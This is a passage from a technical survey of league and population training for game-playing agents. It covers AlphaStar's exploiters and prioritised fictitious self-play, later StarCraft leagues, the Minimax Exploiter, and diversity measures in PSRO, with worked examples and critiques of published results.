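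DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), an article for general readers, compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player improve by practising particular strategies against them. It also reports that fictitious self-play, the deep-learning form of fictitious play, was not enough to produce strong agents.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious play would draw all the saved players equally often. But a strong main agent wins almost every game against most of them and learns next to nothing from doing so. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) makes the choice depend on how well the learner is currently doing against each player. Write $x_B$ for the learner's win rate against player $B$ and choose a weighting function $f$. PFSP then draws $B$ with probability

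$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If $f$ is constant, this is ordinary fictitious play. The league's default is

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$$

for some positive $p$. This weight is zero for a player the learner always beats and highest for one it never beats. A larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative is $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$, the variance of a single game's result when wins count 1 and losses 0. It is highest for evenly matched opponents and zero for hopeless ones as well as trivial ones.

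Suppose the learner beats three saved players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With $p=2$, the hard weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 gives the third row below.

| Weighting | Player beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (fictitious play) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $1-x$ | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

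The PFSP weighting matters most when a dangerous strategy is rare. In a league of 100 players, for example, the learner might win 95% of its games against 99 of them but only 10% against the last, an exploiter with an unusual attack. Its average win rate would be about 94%, and learning a complete defence would raise that by less than one percentage point. Under fictitious play, only one game in a hundred would be against the exploiter. Under PFSP with the weighting $(1-x)^2$, 77% would be. Once the learner beat the exploiter 95% of the time, that share would drop to 1%.

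The $x(1-x)$ weighting would give the same exploiter only about 2% of the games, too few for this purpose. The league uses this weighting for main exploiters and struggling main agents, which need opponents they can sometimes beat.

As $p$ grows, PFSP comes closer to playing only the hardest opponent. Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst win rate instead of the average one. But the worst case covers only players already in the league, so a strategy that no exploiter has found gets no weight. The convergence proof for fictitious play assumes equal weight on all past strategies, and Vinyals and colleagues do not prove a similar result for PFSP.

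### Who gets paid for what

All the agents receive +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The exploiters receive no other reward, so they gain nothing extra for novelty, for differing from the rest of the league or for exposing a flaw. They become specialists because main exploiters face a narrow set of opponents, and because resets return exploiters to their starting point before they can become good all-round players. An attack that any prepared opponent would easily defeat still wins if the main agents are not prepared for it, so an exploiter may be a poor player in general even though it is trained to win every game.

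Only the main agents are rewarded for anything besides winning. In some training games, a main agent receives a strategy summary drawn at random from the human data and earns extra rewards for following it. One reward depends on the edit distance between the target build order and the actual one, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Another depends on the Hamming distance between the target and actual lists of units, buildings and upgrades, which is the number of entries that differ. Each type of reward is active with a probability of 25%. In other training games, the agent gets no summary and chooses its own strategy, as it did when it later played against humans.

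Training also penalises every agent, including the exploiters, more heavily the further its action probabilities move from those of the imitation policy. The whole league therefore searches for strategies near human play, although this evidently still allows a wide range. Diego Schwimer, a professional player quoted in DeepMind's October article, thought AlphaStar's strategies and style were entirely its own.

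These rewards are for closeness to a human strategy, not for being different from other agents, and the variety comes from using many different human strategies as targets. An earlier version of the league instead gave each agent its own learning objective, which might include building more of a particular unit, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019). Like PSRO, that version ended with a mixture, and it drew the agents for its matches from the league's equilibrium distribution. It won 5–0 against each of two professional players. The later league produced one network per race, so whatever the population had discovered had to fit into a single policy.

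### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in a smaller setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and training limited to 10 billion steps. At 50,000 steps per second, a main agent in the full league trained for about 190 billion steps. They started with main agents only and then added each type of exploiter. The last column gives each league's relative population performance, expressed here as a win rate.

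| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both measures rise at each step. The second column probably favors the full league a little, because the agents used to compute the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the original training run, and a league with its own league exploiters has likely trained against similar play. Vinyals and colleagues call the third column a measure of exploitability, but they did not train a new attacker for the comparison, so it can only reflect weaknesses that some agent in the comparison could already exploit.

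The AlphaStar researchers also compared ways of choosing opponents for main agents in a league without exploiters. For each method, they recorded the main agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players by PFSP | 1273 | 70% |
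| Current version only (naive self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |

On average, naive self-play had an older version that beat it more often than not, even though its rating was within 21 Elo points of the best method's. The rating alone would have given little reason to train against past players. Methods that train only against past players retain much more of their ability to beat older versions, but they learn far more slowly. Combining the two gives both benefits, which is a good argument for including some self-play in a population method.

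Human data made an even bigger difference than the exploiters. An agent trained without any reached an Elo of only 149, while the imitation policy scored 936 with no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy reached 1020. Adding the penalty for leaving that policy raised the rating to 1400, and adding the rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1540, the starting point of the exploiter experiment. The two exploiter types therefore added 284 points to a system that got most of its strength from human games. Some of the test agents were trained to follow human strategies, which may exaggerate the gap, but it would be hard to argue from these numbers that a league can generate useful variety without human data.

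### How robust was AlphaStar?

Results from the full league suggest that the main agents became harder to beat during training. They beat a growing share of held-out agents, each of which played one of 17 strategies the researchers had picked from human play. An equilibrium of the meta-game among all saved players put most of its weight on recent ones, as one would expect if the newer agents had kept the skills of the older ones.

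Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter but only about 200 among the main agents alone, which mostly improved over time instead of cycling. More of the possible trios include an exploiter, but that explains little of the difference. If a quarter of the saved players were main agents, about one trio in 65 would consist only of main agents, whereas only one cycle in 15,000 did.

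Main exploiters did worse against the league as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but it could equally mean that the exploiters were no longer good enough at finding weaknesses. Each main exploiter started from the same imitation policy and had the same 4 billion steps to train, while the main agents had weeks of accumulated training. An exploiter that failed might therefore have missed a weakness that takes longer than a day to find.

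AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, ranking above 99.8% of human players. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 25 with Protoss and 18 with each of the other two. Its opponents did not know whom they were facing and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that games played under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the professionals who had lost to the January version, said in DeepMind's October article that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

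Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack that uses defensive towers as weapons. They blame poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing. The evidence is limited, because the final Protoss agent lost only 3 of its 14 ladder games against other Protoss players. But the example is still a problem for the league's designers, because a cannon rush was among the 17 strategies in their held-out tests. According to DeepMind's January article, cannon rushes were also popular early in the training of the earlier league, before agents moved on to other strategies. Training against one version of an attack, or passing a test against it, does not guarantee a defence against a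 human who carries it out differently.

### TStarBot-X: the league on a smaller budget

Few research groups could afford to train 12 agents for 44 days on DeepMind's scale. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the league at Tencent with a system that generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They trained one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg on a single map. The main agent kept improving, but over several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a narrow range of units.

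The exploiters' resets depended on a large compute budget. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within one training period. At Tencent, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days per period, which would have left the league with very few exploiters. Shorter periods produced exploiters that were too weak to threaten the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. Tencent's imitation policy was also weaker than DeepMind's, so exploiters needed more training to recover from each reset.

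Han and colleagues made two main changes to the exploiters. One was to give them different starting points. They trained six extra imitation policies, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as a rush with worker units. A "specific exploiter" starts from one of these policies and stays close to it, so it has much less to explore.

The other change was to add an "adaptive evolutionary exploiter", which after each training period continues from one of its own saved versions that no later version has built on. Among the versions that win between 20% and 50% of their games against the main agent, it picks the one closest to 50%. If no version qualifies, the exploiter restarts from its initial imitation policy. Han and colleagues had also tried always continuing from the most successful version. With short training periods, this filled the league with strong exploiters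 that all used similar strategies, and the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning changed abruptly.

In week-long comparisons at full scale, the exploiters in the new league used a much wider range of units and buildings than those in the rebuilt AlphaStar league. The new league's relative population performance was only slightly higher overall, but clearly higher for its main agents. This is roughly what a designer would want, since the exploiters exist only to improve the main agent. It also suggests that a varied set of opponents can be useful without being much stronger overall.

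After 57 days, the final agent won 35 of 36 games against two Grandmasters and two players from Master, the tier below. This result is limited evidence about the exploiters because the agent also had other help. Hand-written rules taught it facts such as which building to put up after seeing enemy aircraft, and late in training, a term that kept it close to its previous version sped up its improvement considerably. One of the Grandmasters, who won one game out of five, found it poor at handling several tasks at once.

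Han and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's published games against humans and found that in Zerg-against-Zerg games, its Zerg agent built only four types of unit besides workers. A varied league evidently does not guarantee a varied main agent. The final Zerg agent still won five of its six ladder games against other Zerg players.

### ROA-Star: giving the exploiters a target

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss on one map and again found that the exploiters became less able to beat the main agent as training went on. They suggest that late in training, an exploiter that searches freely is unlikely to find a strategy that still works. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore assigns most exploiters a strategy to try.

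The targets come from 193 strategy summaries taken from human games. As the main agent practises these strategies, the system tracks the agent's win rate with each one and how far its build order strays from the target. Each time an exploiter resets, it becomes one of three types.

- An exploitative exploiter (30% of resets) takes one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. It starts as a copy of the current main agent and spends its whole training period refining that strategy, so it tends to uncover weaknesses in the detailed control of units.
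- An explorative exploiter (50%) takes one of the strategies that the main agent follows least faithfully. It starts from the imitation policy and looks for weaknesses in overall strategy.
- The remaining 20% are ordinary AlphaStar exploiters with no target.

Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, exploiters with a target are also rewarded for following it. An explorative exploiter could collect most of AlphaStar's edit-distance reward by building the common units on the list and leaving out the few that made the strategy work. Huang and colleagues replaced this with a reward for each correct item that stops at the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushes the agent towards the item it missed. In tests on six neglected build orders, agents trained with AlphaStar's rewards never learned to complete any of them. With the new method, agents that had built everything else correctly got the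 last item right 50% to 80% of the time.

ROA-Star also adds a network, trained on human games, that estimates what the opponent is building out of sight. Agents earn a reward for scouting that makes this estimate more accurate. To separate the components' effects, Huang and colleagues trained several versions for five days with the same computing resources and compared them by their main agent's lowest win rate against any other version's main agent.

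| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters given random strategies | 12% |
| With exploiters given chosen strategies | 21% |
| With opponent modelling and scouting reward only | 19% |
| ROA-Star (chosen strategies and opponent modelling) | 50% |

Choosing the exploiters' strategies worked better than drawing them at random, but opponent modelling alone helped about as much as the better exploiters. Combining the two worked far better than either, possibly because varied opponents are of limited use to an agent that cannot tell which one it is facing.

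After ten days, the gap had become very large. The lowest win rate of ROA-Star's main agent against any saved player from either league was 44%, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar, and the leagues' relative population performance was 0.78 to 0.22. ROA-Star's league still contained exploiters that were an even match for its main agent. Because these better-directed exploiters kept finding weaknesses, the result supports the explanation that AlphaStar's exploiters declined because they were poor at finding weaknesses, rather than because its main agent had few left. However, the rebuilt AlphaStar had only about 5% as many training steps per main agent as the original, so its 1% win rate is weak evidence about DeepMind's finished agent.

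Huang and colleagues then ran a kind of test that the Battle.net games had left out, in which three professional Protoss players each played 20 games against the same agent after its 50 days of training. The players had two sessions a week apart and could watch replays between games. The researchers encouraged them to try different strategies to find a weakness. Two of the players had chosen to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

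The agent won 10 of 20 games against each of two players and 12 of 20 against the third. Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could beat it consistently, and they call the agent superhuman. A total of 32 wins and 28 losses looks more like parity with strong professionals. The agent also took an early lead against all three players, but its win rate fell as they got to know it. Twenty games may not have been enough to show where the decline would end. Even so, these matches are much better evidence about exploitability than a ladder rating, because the opponents had the time, the information and, in two cases, a financial reason to look for weaknesses.

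### Minimax Exploiter: using the opponent's own evaluation

ROA-Star uses human strategies to narrow an exploiter's search, but many games have no human strategies to draw on. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) instead guide the exploiter using the agent it is attacking. They wanted faster training because several of them worked at the games company Ubisoft, where a game in development can change from one day to the next and developers can't wait weeks for a league to finish.

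An exploiter with a win-loss reward gets no feedback until the game ends. But the frozen main agent contains a function that estimates how well it will do after each action open to it. Write $V$ for the highest of these estimates in the position that the exploiter's move has produced. In a zero-sum game, a bad position for the main agent is a good one for the exploiter. As long as the game continues, the exploiter's reward for the move therefore becomes

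$$R'=R-\alpha\gamma V$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. A move that ends the game earns only $R$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added signal. Suppose a win is worth 10 points, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is close to 1. If the main agent's estimated return after the exploiter's move is −5 points, the exploiter immediately gains about 0.05 points, and if the estimate is +5, it loses the same amount.

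An exploiter rewarded at every step may circle through favourable positions forever instead of finishing the game. Bairamian and colleagues therefore shift the added reward term down so that it is never positive. They acknowledge that the best policy under the new reward may still differ from the best policy for winning, but they accept this for exploiters and leave the main agent's reward unchanged.

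An exploiter guided by the main agent's own value estimates can miss the most valuable exploits, because those arise in positions that the main agent misjudges. A strong signal from these estimates would steer the exploiter towards positions that the main agent already rates as bad. In a Connect 4 experiment, an agent that learned solely from the flawed evaluations of an opponent that looked only three moves ahead lost most of its games. With $\alpha$ set to 0.01 and the normal reward included, the exploiter learned much faster than one that received only the final result.

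The largest test was in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. The league had one main agent and one main exploiter, and used no human data. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85% of its games against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league with the Minimax Exploiter produced 16 finished exploiters, and the league with the ordinary exploiter produced 13. In 1,000 duels per pairing, the main agent trained against Minimax Exploiters won 80% against the one trained against ordinary exploiters. It also won 66% and 70% against main agents whose exploiters had been rewarded for landing hits or for avoiding them.

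Simple rewards like these are sometimes enough. In the Atari game Boxing, where the penalty for getting hit is small, a reward for landing punches worked better than the minimax reward. The *For Honor* comparison also used only the best training run for each type of exploiter, and the main agents played only against one another. Their win rates rank the four agents but do not measure how much a new attacker could gain against the winner.

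## Reward terms that pay agents to differ

Repeating the same training with different random seeds is the easiest way to get a varied population, but it can miss some strategies. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, tested this in cooperative games, where two agents share one reward. In the simplest game, both agents have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained four self-play policies from different seeds, repeated this five times, and recorded where each policy met a copy of itself. On average, each group of four policies covered 2.8 landmarks. Only one group covered all four, and in another group every policy settled on the same landmark.

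That average is close to chance, since four policies that each picked a landmark at random would cover 2.7 on average. The seeds duplicated one another without favouring any particular landmark. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup, the policies by contrast converged on one behaviour. All 20 self-play policies spent at least two thirds of their recorded cooking steps fetching onions and putting them in the pot, and 0% serving soup. Agents trained with these partners almost never loaded onions themselves, and they scored nothing with the least compatible of four unfamiliar partners. Adding earlier checkpoints of the same policies did not help, because the checkpoints behaved the same way but less skilfully.

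Two methods in the comparison reward partners for being different. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) rewards the population for disagreeing about which action to take, and CoMeDi rewards each new partner for being incompatible with earlier ones. In the landmark game, where a successful meeting earns 2 points, MEP raised the score with the worst partner from 0 to 0.62, and CoMeDi raised it to 1.40. But in two other games, both did worse than plain self-play. CoMeDi also trains its final agent differently, so its diversity bonus may not be the only cause of its results.

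In a cooperative game, any convention works as long as both partners share it. In a competitive game, opponents can exploit predictable play, which creates some variety without a bonus. But Tencent's researchers still found their StarCraft league filling up with exploiters that used similar strategies, and designers of competitive populations often add an explicit reward for variety.

### The general objective

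In PSRO, each new policy is a best response to the opponents' current meta-strategy $\sigma$. Bighashdel and colleagues describe adding a diversity measure to this step as one of the main ways to redesign it. The new policy then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \big[\,J(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,\text{Div}(\pi;\Pi)\,\big]$$

where $J$ is the task reward, $\Pi$ is the existing population and Div is a number that grows as $\pi$ becomes less like the members of $\Pi$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task reward a policy may give up in order to be different. With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, a policy that earns 0.1 less still wins if its diversity is more than 0.2 higher. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary PSRO.

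The difficult part is choosing Div. It can compare policies by their results against a set of opponents or by what they do. Balduzzi and colleagues argue for comparing results, because they aren't interested in differences that never affect an outcome or in agents that find new ways to lose.

### Comparing results

Each policy has a row in the payoff table, which lists its average payoff against every opponent in the current population. This row is its payoff vector. Against rock, paper and scissors, "always rock" has the payoff vector (0, −1, 1). Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all mixtures of a population's payoff vectors its gamescape:

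$$\mathcal{G}(\Pi_1\,|\,\Pi_2)=\Big\{\sum_j \alpha_j m_j:\ \alpha_j\ge 0,\ \sum_j\alpha_j=1\Big\}$$

Here $m_j$ is the payoff vector of policy $j$ in $\Pi_1$ against the opponents in $\Pi_2$. The gamescape of rock-paper-scissors is a triangle with one corner for each strategy. Adding a second copy of scissors does not change its shape. In a purely transitive game, the gamescape is a line.

Balduzzi and colleagues' own measure, effective diversity, uses the equilibrium $\sigma^*$ of the meta-game:

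$$\text{Div}_{\text{eff}}(\Pi)=\sigma^{*\top}\lfloor M\rfloor_+\,\sigma^*$$

The brackets replace every negative payoff in the table $M$ with zero. Effective diversity is therefore what a player would win on average if both sides drew their policies from the equilibrium and losses scored zero. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1/3, because a player wins a third of the games. If one policy beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that policy alone and effective diversity is zero. Policies outside the equilibrium never count, even if they would be useful against an opponent that nobody has found yet.

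The rectified Nash response is a training method built on this idea. For each policy in the equilibrium, it trains a successor only against the opponents that the policy already beats or ties with, so the successor builds on existing strengths and ignores weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and on a continuous version of the game. The method produced stronger populations than ordinary PSRO, and both did far better than self-play.

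AlphaStar's main agents followed nearly the opposite rule and played most often against the opponents they lost to. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* cites this as evidence that fixing weaknesses can matter more than amplifying strengths. It also describes how the rectified method fails in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, which beats each of the other three by 0.4. If the population already contains rock, paper and scissors, rock's successor trains against an equal mix of rock and scissors. Another rock player would earn 0.5 on average against this mix and X only 0.4, so the method returns rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors, and X never joins the population. Ordinary PSRO finds X immediately, because X is the only strategy with a positive average payoff against an equal mix of all three.

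*Modelling Behavioural Diversity* proposes a measure that also counts policies outside the equilibrium. It uses a determinantal point process, a model from quantum physics that draws random subsets and favours those whose members are unlike each other. In this case, the chance of drawing a particular group of policies is proportional to the squared volume of the box that their payoff vectors span. Two policies with identical payoff vectors span no volume, so the process never draws both. The diversity of the population is the expected size of the subset, or expected cardinality:

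$$\text{Div}_{\text{card}}(\Pi)=\text{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_m\frac{\mu_m}{1+\mu_m},\qquad L=MM^\top$$

The eigenvalues of $L$, written $\mu_m$, measure how far the payoff vectors extend in each independent direction. Each direction adds between 0 and 1 to the sum. For rock and paper, both eigenvalues are 1, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. A near-copy of an existing policy adds very little, which is an advantage over counting the independent directions.

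The two measures give very different answers in the game with X. The last column shows population exploitability.

| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| rock, paper | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| rock, paper, scissors, scissors | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.4 |
| rock, paper, scissors, X | 0 | 2.15 | 0 |

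Adding X makes the population unexploitable and raises expected cardinality, but effective diversity falls to zero because a single policy now dominates. Adding a second copy of scissors also raises expected cardinality, although the copy gives a player nothing new to use. Neither measure tracks population exploitability in the middle rows. Another drawback of expected cardinality is that it depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten would raise the value for rock and paper from 1 to 1.98, unless the designer first rescales the payoff vectors.

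Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, measure the distance from the gamescape directly. If the new policy has payoff vector $m$, its diversity is

$$\text{Div}_{\text{res}}(\pi)=\min_{\beta_j\ge 0,\ \sum_j\beta_j=1}\big\|M^\top\beta-m\big\|^2$$

This reward term is zero if some mixture of existing policies gets the same results as the new policy, and it grows as the new policy's results move further from those of the closest mixture. A copy of an existing scissors policy therefore gets no reward. But unusually bad results count as much as unusually good ones, so the term can reward a policy for losing. The distance to the closest mixture has no simple formula, so Liu, Jia and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it.

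A year later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put several of these measures into one form:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{uni}}(\Pi)=\sum_m f(\mu_m)$$

The $\mu_m$ are now the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between every pair of policies. A designer chooses how to describe each policy, how to compute similarity and which function $f$ to apply. Describing policies by their payoff vectors, computing similarity as the inner product and setting $f(\mu)=\mu/(1+\mu)$ gives expected cardinality again. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that their methods can enlarge the gamescape, and they report lower exploitability than strong PSRO baselines. However, Yao and colleagues point out that the new measure proposed by Liu, Yu and colleagues describes policies only by their payoff vectors. Two policies that get the same results against the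 current opponents still count as the same policy, even if one would lose badly to the next opponent and the other would win.

### Comparing behaviour

Comparing what policies do avoids this dependence on results. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore combine their payoff term with a second term, which has its own weight and compares the situations the policies reach and the actions they take there:

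$$\text{Div}_{\text{beh}}(\pi)=D_f\big(\rho_{\pi,\sigma_2}\,\|\,\rho_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\big)$$

The distribution $\rho$ records how often each combination of situation and action occurs, and $D_f$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Both distributions come from games against the same opponents, who play $\sigma_2$. Large games have too many situations to list, so the method trains a small network on the situations that existing policies reach. The network predicts poorly in unfamiliar situations, and the new policy receives a bonus for reaching situations where the prediction errors are large.

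How much two policies differ in behaviour poorly predicts how much their results will differ. Liu, Jia and colleagues point out that one different turn in a maze can decide whether an agent gets out, while many other differences don't affect the outcome. Yao and colleagues add that this term compares the new policy only with the current equilibrium mixture, not the whole population. A policy that the equilibrium has dropped could therefore return and count as new.

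Liu, Jia and colleagues tested each term in a game where players choose points on a plane and a safe strategy has to cover seven separate peaks. They added the terms to Pipeline PSRO, a version that trains several best responses in parallel. (The figures add up both players' gains without halving them.)

| Method | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PSRO | 0.547 |
| Pipeline PSRO, no diversity term | 0.132 |
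| With behaviour term | 0.411 |
| With payoff term | 0.138 |
| With both | 0.133 |

Rewarding unusual behaviour alone made the result three times worse, and the combined method did no better than using no diversity term. Liu, Jia and colleagues argue that exploitability is the wrong test here, because it measures only the one mixture that PSRO returns. They prefer population effectivity, the payoff that the best mixture can guarantee against any opponent. By that measure the combined method came first against four of the five sets of opponents they used, but its lead over Pipeline PSRO was never more than about 0.0054. The results were more favourable in a simulated eleven-a-side football game, where the combined method won about 60% of its matches against other methods, although no attacker was trained to look for its weaknesses.

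Yao and colleagues' method, Policy Space Diversity PSRO (PSD-PSRO), measures the distance from everything the population could already do. The diversity of a new policy is its distance from the nearest mixture in the policy hull $\mathcal{H}(\Pi)$:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{hull}}(\pi)=\min_{\pi^k\in\mathcal{H}(\Pi)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi^k(s)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and is zero only if they are identical. The formula averages it over the situations $s$ that the new policy reaches. The distance does not depend on payoffs, so two policies with the same results can still count as different.

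Finding the nearest mixture exactly would be slow, so Yao and colleagues draw a few mixtures at random and use the smallest distance among them. This can overstate how new a policy is, because the sample may not include the nearest mixture. The calculation took only 7.9% of the computing time in Leduc poker, compared with 59.9% for training best responses.

### When a larger gamescape picks the wrong policy

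Most work on diversity terms before PSD-PSRO justified them by showing that they enlarge the gamescape. Yao and colleagues use a single counterexample to prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability.

The opponent chooses rock, paper or scissors. The learner can also use improved versions called R′, P′ and S′. Each improved version does everything the ordinary one does and also beats it. The learner's population is scissors, R′ and P′, and the opponent's is rock and paper. (Yao and colleagues also give the opponent an even mixture of rock and paper, which does not affect the argument.) The table shows the learner's payoffs, including those against scissors, which the opponent has not discovered yet.

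| Learner's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| R′ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| P′ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: S′ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half R′ | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the learner can add one of the two candidates. Against rock and paper, S′ gets the same results as scissors, so it lies inside the gamescape, at distance zero. The half-rock candidate has the payoff vector (0.5, −1), which is about 0.35 from the nearest point of the gamescape, (0.75, −0.75). A measure based on the gamescape therefore favours the half-rock candidate.

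But S′ is the useful candidate, because with it the learner can play R′, P′ and S′ equally often and earn 1/3 on average whatever the opponent does. Without S′, the learner can guarantee at most 1/5, by playing scissors and R′ two fifths of the time each and P′ the rest. The half-rock candidate does not raise this guarantee, because R′ does at least as well against every opponent. An opponent limited to rock and paper always loses 1 to P′. Population exploitability is half the difference between that loss and the learner's guarantee, which is ½(1 − 1/3) = 1/3 with S′ and ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.40 with the other candidate.

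The population with the larger gamescape is thus more exploitable, so a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower exploitability. Yao and colleagues also give an example in a symmetric game.

The proof covers only the diversity term. The full objective also includes task reward, and P′ already earns 1 against both opponents. The half-rock candidate earns at most 0.5, so the objective would not choose it unless $\lambda$ was above 1. Even then, adding it would waste a training run but do no direct harm, because population exploitability would stay at 0.40.

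### What a larger policy hull guarantees

Yao and colleagues prove that a population is never more exploitable than another whose hull lies inside its own, because the other's mixtures remain available. They then state the stronger result that, in PSD-PSRO, each new policy strictly enlarges the hull "and hence" reduces population exploitability until it reaches zero.

The proof establishes only the first part, that the new policy lies outside the hull. The result about nested hulls allows population exploitability to stay the same when the hull grows. This happens in the paper's own counterexample, where the half-rock candidate enlarges the hull and leaves population exploitability at 0.40. It can also happen when the new policy is a best response. In the game with X, adding scissors to rock and paper enlarges the hull, but population exploitability stays at 0.4 until X is added. However,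 if the objective's best policy for each player lies inside the hull, the population already contains an equilibrium. That guarantee is valuable, and ordinary PSRO with exact best responses has it too.

Distance from the hull also doesn't always identify the better of two candidates. The next table adds two more candidates to Yao and colleagues' example. It uses straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, because KL divergence is infinite when a candidate uses a move that the population never plays.

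| Candidate | Distance from gamescape | Distance from policy hull | Population exploitability after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S′ | 0 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| half rock, half R′ | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| rock | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| half scissors, half S′ | 0 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Distance from the gamescape is zero for exactly the two candidates that help. Distance from the policy hull correctly ranks S′ above the half-rock candidate, but it ranks plain rock as high as S′. It also ranks rock well above the mixture of scissors and S′, although rock is useless here and the mixture is not. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither of these two enlarged hulls contains the other. The policy hull is a sounder target than the gamescape because it doesn't depend on which opponents happen to be in the table, but a policy's distance from existing policies is still no evidence that it is worth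 having.

### PSD-PSRO in experiments

The first large test used a table of payoffs between 888 StarCraft II policies from the AlphaStar project. Each policy counts as one move, so a player's strategy is a set of 888 probabilities and no new StarCraft training takes place. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity* had already reported that expected cardinality brought exploitability close to zero on this table with fewer than 50 policies. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, PSD-PSRO reduced both exploitability and population exploitability more effectively than ordinary PSRO, Pipeline PSRO, the rectified Nash response, expected cardinality, and Liu, Jia and colleagues' combined method.

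They also varied $\lambda$ in the game with seven peaks and in Leduc poker. The figures are the exploitability of the final population.

| $\lambda$ | Seven peaks | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no diversity term) | 0.409 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | not tested | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.664 |
| 50 | 0.082 | not tested |

With the best weight, the diversity term reduced exploitability by about 96% in the game with seven peaks and 40% in Leduc poker. The gain in the first game is so large because ordinary PSRO gets stuck and never explores most of the peaks. Even a weight of 50 is much better than none in that game, while in Leduc poker a weight of 5 is already worse than none. Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing $\lambda$, so a designer has to tune it for each game, which may take several complete training runs.

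In Goofspiel, any deterministic policy loses to a simple counter-strategy, such as bidding one card higher each time. With five cards, exploitability can be computed exactly, and PSD-PSRO again reduced it the most. With eight cards, the researchers could only compare the finished agents by playing them against each other. PSD-PSRO won 57.8% of its games against ordinary PSRO, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO and 64.2% against the rectified Nash response. The rectified method lost to all three other methods. Pipeline PSRO beat ordinary PSRO but did worse against PSD-PSRO than ordinary PSRO did, so the four agents cannot be fully ranked on a single scale of skill.

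The comparisons in Leduc poker and Goofspiel left out the methods designed to enlarge the gamescape directly. Expected cardinality needs a form of evolutionary search that had not scaled to reinforcement learning, and Liu, Jia and colleagues' code for complex games was unavailable. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a diversity term can help PSRO, but they compare the policy hull with gamescape measures only on the StarCraft table and in simpler games.

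### Reserving places for different behaviours

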